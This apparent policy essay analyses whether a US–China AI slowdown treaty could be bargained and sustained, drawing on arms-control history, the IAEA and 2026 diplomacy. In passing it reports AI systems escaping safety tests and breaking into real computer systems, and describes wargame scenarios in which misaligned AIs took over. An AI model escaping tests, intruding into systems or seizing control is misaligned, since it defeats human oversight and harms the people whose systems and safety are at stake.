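Linking AI to other issues gives an agreement more ways to end. Suppose that each year brings a 10 percent chance of a quarrel serious enough to end cooperation on AI, and a separate 10 percent chance of one over minerals. An agreement on AI alone would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a quarrel over either issue ended the whole package, the chance would fall to about 12 percent. Linkage may make quarrels less likely, since both sides have more to lose, but it would have to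 cut the yearly risk on each issue roughly in half for the package to be as likely to last as an agreement on AI alone.

Keeping AI separate from other issues gives only partial protection, because a government can link them whenever it likes. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, which the talks did not cover.

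Rewarding restraint may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, because a country that expects a reward for slowing down has a reason to speed up first so that it can demand more.

### What could change hands

Which side should compensate the other depends on the terms of the treaty. The United States would lose its lead under a deal that lets China catch up, so China would have to offer compensation, as the follower does in the example. China would give up more under a freeze that keeps the United States ahead, so the United States would have to compensate China, much as the nuclear powers promised civilian technology to states that accepted inspection.

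| Possible payment | Who would give it | Can the giver take it back? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States | No, but it can stop later sales | Adds to the compute that the treaty is meant to limit |
| Rented computing in inspected data centres | United States | Yes | China would depend on American goodwill |
| Access to leading models | United States | Yes, almost at once | Chinese companies could train their own models on the outputs |
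| A share of AI revenue | Whoever earns it | Yes, for future payments | Nobody knows how large the revenue will be |
| Critical minerals | China | Yes | Worth less once the United States has other suppliers |

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China in return for restraint on AI, but they fit the theory badly. The United States could not recover them if China broke the treaty, and they would help China race to develop AI. Renting China computing power would be safer because the owner can cut off access.

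Chips may also be worth less to China than they were. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply. Bessent has an interest in playing down the value of what the United States withholds. But if he is right, China would agree to little restraint in exchange for more H200s, and smuggling weakens the offer further by giving Chinese buyers another source. The United States would have to offer better chips, which would also do more to help China catch up.

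The United States and China have already bargained over minerals. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively remove its existing and planned export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. In the same deal, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This shows that one deal can cover both minerals and technology controls. But each government relaxed a restriction on the other, and neither accepted a limit on its own AI.

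### Friedman's objection to Plan A

Plan A offers China mostly benefits in AI itself. Besides a larger share of the world's compute, Friedman lists access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. In return, the United States gets a lower risk of catastrophe and a check on what China is doing, but little on other issues.

Friedman objects that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to be unacceptable in Washington. A treaty that preserved a decisive American lead would be unacceptable in Beijing, because Chinese leaders would see it as containment enforced by technology. He concludes that verification cannot create a bargain as long as one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

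Suppose, for example, that a slowdown is worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China because it makes disaster less likely. China loses 3 from inspections and limits, and the treaty also shifts some advantage, t, from the United States to China. The United States accepts if t is below 3 and China accepts if t is above 2, so they can agree on any t between 2 and 3. Now suppose American leaders are less worried and value the slowdown at only 1. They will accept only a t below 1, but China still needs more than 2, so no deal is possible. Better inspection would not help, because both sides already comply in this example.

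But verification can make a deal possible when distrust is the obstacle. If a slowdown is worth 3 to American leaders when they can confirm Chinese compliance and only 1 when they cannot, inspections could lead them to accept a deal they would otherwise reject. Friedman's argument therefore applies where governments would reject the terms even if they fully trusted each other.

Linkage can help in that case. Suppose China also supplied minerals, which left the United States better off by 3 and China worse off by 1. The less worried American leaders would then accept any t below 4 and China would accept any t above 3, so a deal would be possible. Plan A is not built around an exchange of this kind, so it relies on American leaders being frightened enough to give up much of their lead for safety alone.

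Chinese leaders may also want more in return for restraint than Plan A allows for. Friedman criticises the plan's expectation that the Communist Party will change its position once it grasps how important superintelligence is. Its leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international arrangement that exposed their research, constrained their armed forces and weakened the Party. He points out that China officially supports international work on AI safety but also insists on sovereignty and technological self-reliance.

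A package would also be hard for an American president to deliver. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chips or the equipment for them, could each ask for exemptions or security guarantees. Sebenius warned that every added party brings demands that might leave no terms acceptable to everyone.

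Friedman doesn't rule out cooperation. He recommends starting with narrow obligations and concessions that each side can reverse, including conditional relief from export controls. A government that was cheated would then lose only its latest concession. The weakness of this approach is that small exchanges might take years to build up to a cap on AI, which is longer than Plan A's timetable allows.

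### The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI. Their governments began a new dialogue on AI in 2026, alongside talks on trade. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Some American specialists wanted no bargaining. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and AI help with making weapons. They wanted both countries to leave export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. An exchange that benefits both sides needs no compensation, so adding those disputes could only put it at risk. But this approach would leave out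 any restraint that one side found burdensome.

Bessent led the US side in weekend talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. On 20 September, after the talks, Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) also reports that the two governments agreed to start operating a new Board of Trade and discussed which goods might qualify for lower tariffs. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first held within the two countries' existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

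Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promised a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and another exchange in November. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that term for AI of every kind. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), China also promised at the summit to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the summit brought better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction.

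AI and trade therefore shared a summit, a negotiating forum and some of the same officials, but there is no public sign that either government exchanged one for the other. The AI commitments also required too little of either country to need a concession in return. A channel for warnings helps both countries without slowing either down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

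A commentator quoted by Asia Times before the American midterm elections thought that Washington would refuse the two things China most wanted, access to technology and looser export controls. Consistent with that prediction, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Washington was withdrawing one of the most useful things it could have offered in return for restraint on AI.

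The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day Bessent announced one result on AI, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. This went further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither Bessent's account nor the ministry's included a limit on compute or on the abilities of AI systems.

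It is unclear whether officials also held the formal round of AI talks promised for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, had said that officials would need to use that round to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, five days after the presidents' meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the next round as set for November.

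The presidents deferred the tariff cuts to a mid-December meeting in Miami, and the trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027. Bessent presented the military pledge as separate from the contest over AI. If the pledge is also separate from trade, it could survive the end of the truce, but neither government would lose any trade benefits by breaking it.

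## Would an AI treaty or agency last?

Governments can renew a trade truce one year at a time, but Plan A's agreement has to last about eleven years, and MIRI's halt might have to last for decades. Over that time, presidents change, one side gains on the other, and the technology advances. Liberal institutionalists expect international regimes to survive many such changes, while realists expect these regimes to fail when the balance of power shifts.

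### Why regimes outlive their origins

Keohane's first reason for expecting states to keep old regimes was that replacements are hard to build. Suppose a regime is worth 3 a year to a member and a redesigned one would be worth 3.4. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 0.4 a year is worth 4 in total, so the member will keep the old regime if the burden of negotiating a new one is greater than 4. A regime can therefore fit its members' interests rather badly before anyone replaces it.

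Over the years, members' officials also learn how partners behave, which complaints are serious and whose word they can rely on, and they would lose most of this knowledge if the regime ended. Third, a government that walks out of one agreement damages its reputation and will find it harder to persuade others to sign the next.

These reasons differ in strength for AI. The difficulty of negotiating a replacement deters a government that wants a better regime, but not one that wants no regime, because racing requires no negotiation. Losing information is a stronger deterrent, since a government that expelled foreign inspectors would also lose sight of its rival's data centres. Reputation matters only if a government expects to need more agreements, and it might not expect to need them if it foresees a decisive lead.

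### Do institutions only mirror power?

Mearsheimer argued in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994/95) that institutions have little influence of their own. He held that great powers create them to serve their own interests and ignore or abandon them when those interests change. His main example was NATO, the American-led military alliance. He thought the balance between two superpowers had kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and that NATO was only a product of that balance. He wrote that after the Soviet collapse, NATO would have to disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power.

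NATO survived and took in many new members, which is consistent with the idea that institutions are sticky. But its survival doesn't refute Mearsheimer, because NATO also took on new tasks, and both theories allow for an old institution that continues in a new form.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in "The Promise of Institutionalist Theory" (1995). They accepted that states create institutions for reasons of power and interest, but asked why governments would spend so much money and effort on bodies that had no effect. They also rejected Mearsheimer's view that the theory applies to economics and not to security. A government that misjudges its rival's weapons can lose a war, so it needs reliable information at least as much as a government negotiating tariffs does. And if states worry about relative gains, an institution can show them how the gains are divided.

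The exchange left open how much institutions matter when power shifts, as it would under Plan A, where the American lead in compute shrinks. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* cites the argument that a rising state cannot bind its future leaders, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Friedman similarly argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but gives neither state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

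### What high compliance proves

Governments obey most of their treaties most of the time. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes inferred from this that states rarely need the threat of punishment, and that violations come mainly from unclear rules or a lack of means to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom countered in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that compliance may be high because governments sign treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway.

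They called the amount of change an agreement requires its depth. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but also make cheating more tempting. Suppose a shallow treaty gives each side 2 if both show restraint, 2.2 if it cheats while the other complies, and 1 if both abandon the treaty. By the formula for the repeated game, the treaty can last if the discount factor is at least 0.17. With the payoffs used so far (3, 5 and 1), the minimum is 0.5. For a very deep treaty with payoffs of 5, 12 and 1, it is 0.64. Evidence that states keep shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that they would keep a very deep one.

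The 1972 American–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles was fairly shallow. It froze the number of launchers but allowed each missile to carry several warheads, and both arsenals kept growing. The AI pledges Trump and Xi have made so far are shallower still, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about whether either government would honour a limit on compute.

Deep agreements can last. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them new, and the treaty stayed in force for 31 years.

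### How often do organisations close and members leave?

In a dataset of more than 500 formal intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that over a third had ceased to exist, contrary to the common belief that such organisations almost never close ("Death of International Organizations", 2020). In "What Kills International Organisations?" (2021), she found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause. Organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most likely to close. An AI agreement between two governments would be new and small, and under Plan A it would have little central structure.

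An organisation can also survive without doing its job. In "Life, Death, or Zombie?" (2018), Julia Gray examined international economic organisations and judged about 52 percent to be functioning and about 10 percent to be defunct. She called the remaining 38 percent zombies, meaning that they still met but made no real progress towards their goals. Organisations did better when they had some independence and could attract talented staff, and an AI inspectorate would have to compete for engineers with some of the richest companies in the world.

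An international organisation can survive while members leave it. In "Hello, Goodbye" (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year worldwide. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when others had already left, and when fewer of the members were democracies. Rising nationalism did not explain the pattern. An AI treaty or agency that included China and the United States would start with members whose preferences differ widely, and China is not a democracy.

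The United States has recently left organisations much faster than that, and a single president can end decades of American membership within a year. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the United Nations' climate convention and its panel of climate scientists. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month. Many of the 66 are forums or UN offices that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would not have counted, so comparing the totals would exaggerate the change.

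Most of these organisations can carry on without the United States, though with less money and influence, but a compute treaty could not, because the United States owns most of the world's compute. Figures on the survival of large organisations therefore make an AI agreement look more durable than it would be. Its closest precedents are arms agreements that ended when one party left.

### How arms agreements ended

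| Agreement | Years in operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 with American participation | The United States withdrew |
| New START | 2011–2026 | The treaty expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |

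The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against missiles from countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea. But the treaty had guided American policy on missile defence for more than two decades, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*. The commission considers legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard for governments to leave.

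The INF Treaty failed over a suspected violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the treaty's commission for resolving complaints could not settle the matter. American officials also disliked that the ban did not apply to China. The United States withdrew five years after the accusation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, considers such delay a general fault of arms control, because officials become attached to the process and avoid acting on violations that might end it. A regime can therefore last partly because its members tolerate cheating. Tolerating a violation for five years has the same effect as not detecting it, and an AI treaty might not survive either.

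The Iran deal shows that good verification is not enough to make an agreement last. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on its nuclear programme when Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018. He objected to the terms, which his predecessor had negotiated. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so he could leave without asking Congress. An AI agreement that a president made quickly, without waiting for the Senate, would be just as easy for the next president to abandon.

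New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Quincy Institute. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation during its war in Ukraine, a dispute the treaty did not cover. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries without agreed limits on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*).

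Some restraint can continue after a treaty ends. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying the missiles that the INF Treaty had banned and dropped it only in 2025, according to PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* (2025), though the American government had long said that Russia was violating it. Before New START expired, President Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The Association's *Life After New START* had described such informal restraint as an unstable equilibrium that events inside or outside either country could upset.

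These failures were probably related. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, describes the loss of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START as a step-by-step erosion of the means the two countries had used to manage nuclear competition. More broadly, Uppsala University (2026) reports that verified compliance has declined for thirty years and that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight.

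The strategist Colin Gray drew a more sweeping conclusion, that arms control must fail between hostile states and succeeds only when relations are already good enough to make it unnecessary. The National Institute for Public Policy has revived this argument. The INF Treaty fits it fairly well, since relations were improving when the superpowers signed it. The ABM Treaty fits less well, because the superpowers signed it while arming opposite sides in the Vietnam War, and it lasted through the renewed hostility of the early 1980s.

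For an AI agreement, how long inspectors had access may be more informative than how long the treaties lasted. On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ran for 13 years and ended on schedule. Inspections ran for about 15 years under START I and nine under its successor, New START. Plan A needs 11 years of access, which is within this range. A 30-year halt would need inspections between rivals to last about twice as long as the longest of these.

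### A plan for a deal that may fail

The 48 percent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years that Friedman reports for Plan A implies a yearly risk. If that risk, h, is the same every year, it satisfies

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.52

which gives an h of about 6.3 percent. At that rate, the agreement would have a 49 percent chance of lasting the eleven years to 2040, a 27 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 14 percent chance of lasting thirty. To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, it would need a yearly risk of about 2.3 percent.

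The yearly risk of failure might fall as an agreement ages, since Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's findings suggest that new agreements are the most fragile. If the risk were 12 percent a year for the first three years and 3.8 percent after that, the chance of failure within ten years would still be 48 percent. But an agreement that survived those ten years would have a 46 percent chance of lasting another twenty, compared with 27 percent at the constant rate. The case for a long halt therefore depends heavily on whether the risk falls with time.

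The AI Futures Project does not assume that an AI treaty would last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites the START treaties and the Iran deal as precedents. The plan is therefore designed to secure the necessary benefits of the agreement within a decade or so. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against stopping AI altogether on the same grounds, since if the treaty will eventually fail and the race resume, it is better for AI development to continue under good conditions before then. Kokotajlo accepts that this argument depends on a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says he would see a strong argument for something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could make stable deals lasting decades.

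In the same interview, Kokotajlo ranks the deal's collapse as the second most worrying way Plan A could fail. He worries more that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, particularly in the early years. A collapse might start with a quarrel over AI or with something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan that led both governments to stop sharing information. Each would then fear that the other was racing, and would probably race too. The governments would probably also destroy the data centres they had held hostage.

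Kokotajlo thinks the collapse of a deal would be messy but no worse than having made no deal, because researchers would understand AI better by then. Forethought worried that a race with far more compute would be faster and more dangerous than one today. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* partly agrees with Kokotajlo. It argues that the danger depends on how much people know about alignment when the race restarts, as well as on how fast the race is. Several years of productive research would support Kokotajlo's view, but if compute had grown and the research had achieved little, the failed deal would have made things worse.

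The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the two countries were already interested in something like Plan A at the start, and these went much better on average. But in one, the governments restricted compute without opening up the research, and after several years they had learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games like this. So few games can't show how likely this outcome is, but Plan A spans the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

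A deal could limit the hardware available for a new race if it failed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. He thought rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a secret project more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world with almost no data centres than in one full of them.

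### Who settles a dispute?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the missing decision procedure is probably not an oversight the AI Futures Project could easily correct, because any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Two countries cannot outvote each other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. Yet without a procedure, both governments would put much of their economies at risk with no agreed way to settle a dispute before it became a crisis. The critique predicts that this would deter them from signing.

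In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo defends the loose structure as realistic and hopes that case-by-case arguments would eventually develop into a more formal process, with experts making most of the judgements. An AI Futures Project author replied to the critic in writing, inviting him to propose a better structure and saying the group might put more work into one later.

Both sides have some historical support. The INF Treaty's commission had no neutral judge and could not resolve the dispute that ended the treaty, so a formal body might not save Plan A either. But the nuclear treaties fixed their main limits in advance, while under Plan A governments would have to keep deciding what the rules were. American and Russian officials could argue about whether a particular missile broke the rules, but they did not have to decide every few months how many warheads to allow.

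Frequent bargaining can put an agreement at substantial risk even if each dispute is unlikely to end it. If each serious dispute had a 1 percent chance of ending the agreement, 65 disputes over ten years, or one every eight weeks, would produce a 48 percent chance of collapse.

Some disputes would also be about how to divide the gains. In the early 2030s, Plan A's members have to agree on limits for robots, which *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Per-capita limits would reduce China's lead in robots. Limits based on the number each country already had would preserve that lead, and the United States would object.

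A default rule could prevent some stalemates without a deciding vote. For example, the governments could agree that companies may not use a disputed training method until both approve it. The more cautious side would then have a veto, and a failure to agree would not end the deal. But a government that was behind might see such vetoes as a way to keep it behind. Friedman favours third-party dispute resolution, withdrawal periods, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leaders.

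A withdrawal period gives the other side time to respond, but its usefulness depends on how fast the technology advances. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. Missile programmes take years, so six months was a useful warning. According to Forethought, an intelligence explosion in 2033 could take about two weeks, so a state that gave notice and kept its compute could complete one long before the notice period ended.

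### Rules that go out of date

New technology can also make arms treaties outdated. In 1985, the American government announced a new interpretation of the 1972 ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences using technology unavailable when the treaty was signed. The dispute lasted for years. As New START neared its end, the Quincy Institute called for a new agreement to cover weapons such as Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and Poseidon torpedo.

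Technical change produced new weapons beyond those the treaties covered, but the old limits kept their meaning. A warhead that counted towards the limit of 1,550 in 2011 was about as destructive in 2026. A limit on AI training loses its meaning much faster. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years to keep out equally capable models.

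A lower limit would also become harder to enforce because, as Alexander warns, universities' computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI. A nuclear treaty does not have this problem, since making bomb material still requires large, specialised plants.

Some regimes have handled technical change well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. Members have tightened these limits several times without negotiating a new treaty. This works partly because there are many members, none of which can block a decision alone, and partly because industry found substitutes for the chemicals. The United States and China would each insist on a veto over limits on AI, and powerful AI has no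 substitute that would make those limits easy to accept.

An AI regime could therefore become obsolete without anyone openly breaking it. In the discussion of Plan A, the commenter who proposed destroying chip factories imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method. American regulators, who have 200 staff and must also handle complaints about everything from bias to the effect of data centres on fish, take months to respond. By then companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and no president thinks it worth a confrontation. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two. Plan A includes substantial measures to slow this progress. Each decision in the story is reasonable for an overworked official, though, and together such decisions could turn the regime into what Julia Gray calls a zombie.

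AI might also make agreements last longer. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that AI systems will get better at enforcement and that reliable lie detectors for people would make cheating much harder, because a leader who refused a test would need an excuse. The reviewer puts the chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time at about 70 percent. In Plan A's story, lie detectors for AIs become reliable in 2037. If detectors for people came no sooner, the agreement would have to survive its first eight years without them. At a 6.3 percent risk of failure each year, it would have about a 41 percent chance of failing in that time.

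## Does the history of the IAEA support an IAEA for AI?

The IAEA has operated since 1957 and outlived the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can build an inspectorate that lasts. But it mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, while an agency that enforced an AI deal between the United States and China would have to inspect the two strongest AI powers.

### From OpenAI's proposal to the Paris Call

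In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence". They thought any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute would eventually have to answer to an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The next month Guterres said he favoured an agency for AI inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one.

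States have not created an IAEA for AI. In 2024, an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres decided against recommending an agency for the time being. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can carry out inspections. The panel may need years to gain authority. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for such a body, followed almost two decades of international assessments, according to a critique that *International AI Institutions* cites.

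Interest in an agency revived in September 2026, after AI systems escaped safety tests and broke into real computer systems. That month 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland organised *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. Its signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

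*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed by the next day, along with the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). President Trump instead gathered AI executives in September to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

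France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, which probably explains the extra countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

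In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating the most advanced models, and the companies promised to keep the ability to shut down their models. But the companies agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's version and the Dutch version list verification among urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits it.

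On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN's own news report describes a more modest call to begin discussions (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his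 successor will have to pursue the deadline.

These proposals ask for much less than OpenAI's founders did in 2023, and neither the United States nor China has signed the September call or the Paris Call. In July 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that he was no great supporter of what people call AI governance. He thought AI was too complex for anyone to group Russia, China and the United States together and pretend to manage what happened there. He preferred to seek minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company.

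### How the nuclear agency developed

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The nuclear powers would give the agency uranium, and it would share this with other countries for peaceful uses. This was far less than the Baruch Plan of 1946 had asked for, which was to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The proposed uranium bank never became important. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in July 1957 and gave it the job of spreading civilian nuclear technology while checking that countries did not use its help for military purposes.

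IAEA inspections were limited at first. The Soviet Union resisted them until about 1963, and the first detailed rules, from 1961, applied only to small reactors. Countries accepted inspections of particular reactors or fuel supplies and could run other facilities that inspectors never saw.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, greatly widened the agency's role. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In 1971 the agency adopted a model agreement for these "comprehensive safeguards". Its inspectors audit records, measure material, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon.

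Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site regularly and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. They had missed it because in practice they checked only what Iraq declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it provide more information, allow visits at short notice to a wider range of places, and let inspectors take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 countries now have one in force.

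North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow comprehensive inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993 and made a deal with the United States the next year. That deal broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration more than a decade before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped the programme.

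| Year | Step | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an agency | – |
| 1957 | The Statute enters into force | 4 |
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force | 13 |
| 1971 | The IAEA adopts comprehensive safeguards | 1 |
| 1991 | Inspectors discover Iraq's secret programme | 20 |
| 1997 | The IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol | 6 |
| 2003 | North Korea announces its final withdrawal | 6 |

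AI scenarios assume a much faster pace. In Plan A, the American president proposes a deal in 2029. If the resulting agency followed the IAEA's timetable, it would open in 2033, start comprehensive inspections in 2047 and gain wider powers to look for undeclared sites in 2073, but the plan's handover to AI comes in 2040. Real diplomacy on AI has also moved slowly. By December 2026, OpenAI's proposal was about as old as Eisenhower's speech was when the IAEA opened, and governments had not begun to negotiate a statute.

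Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could agree quickly because a ban on the other tests needed no inspectors once they had left out underground tests, which they did partly because the Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. Inspectors reached Iraq within about six weeks of the Security Council's order, but Iraq had just lost the Gulf War. Plan A requires two great powers to accept intrusive inspections at a similar speed, though neither has been defeated.

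### What the nuclear bargain required

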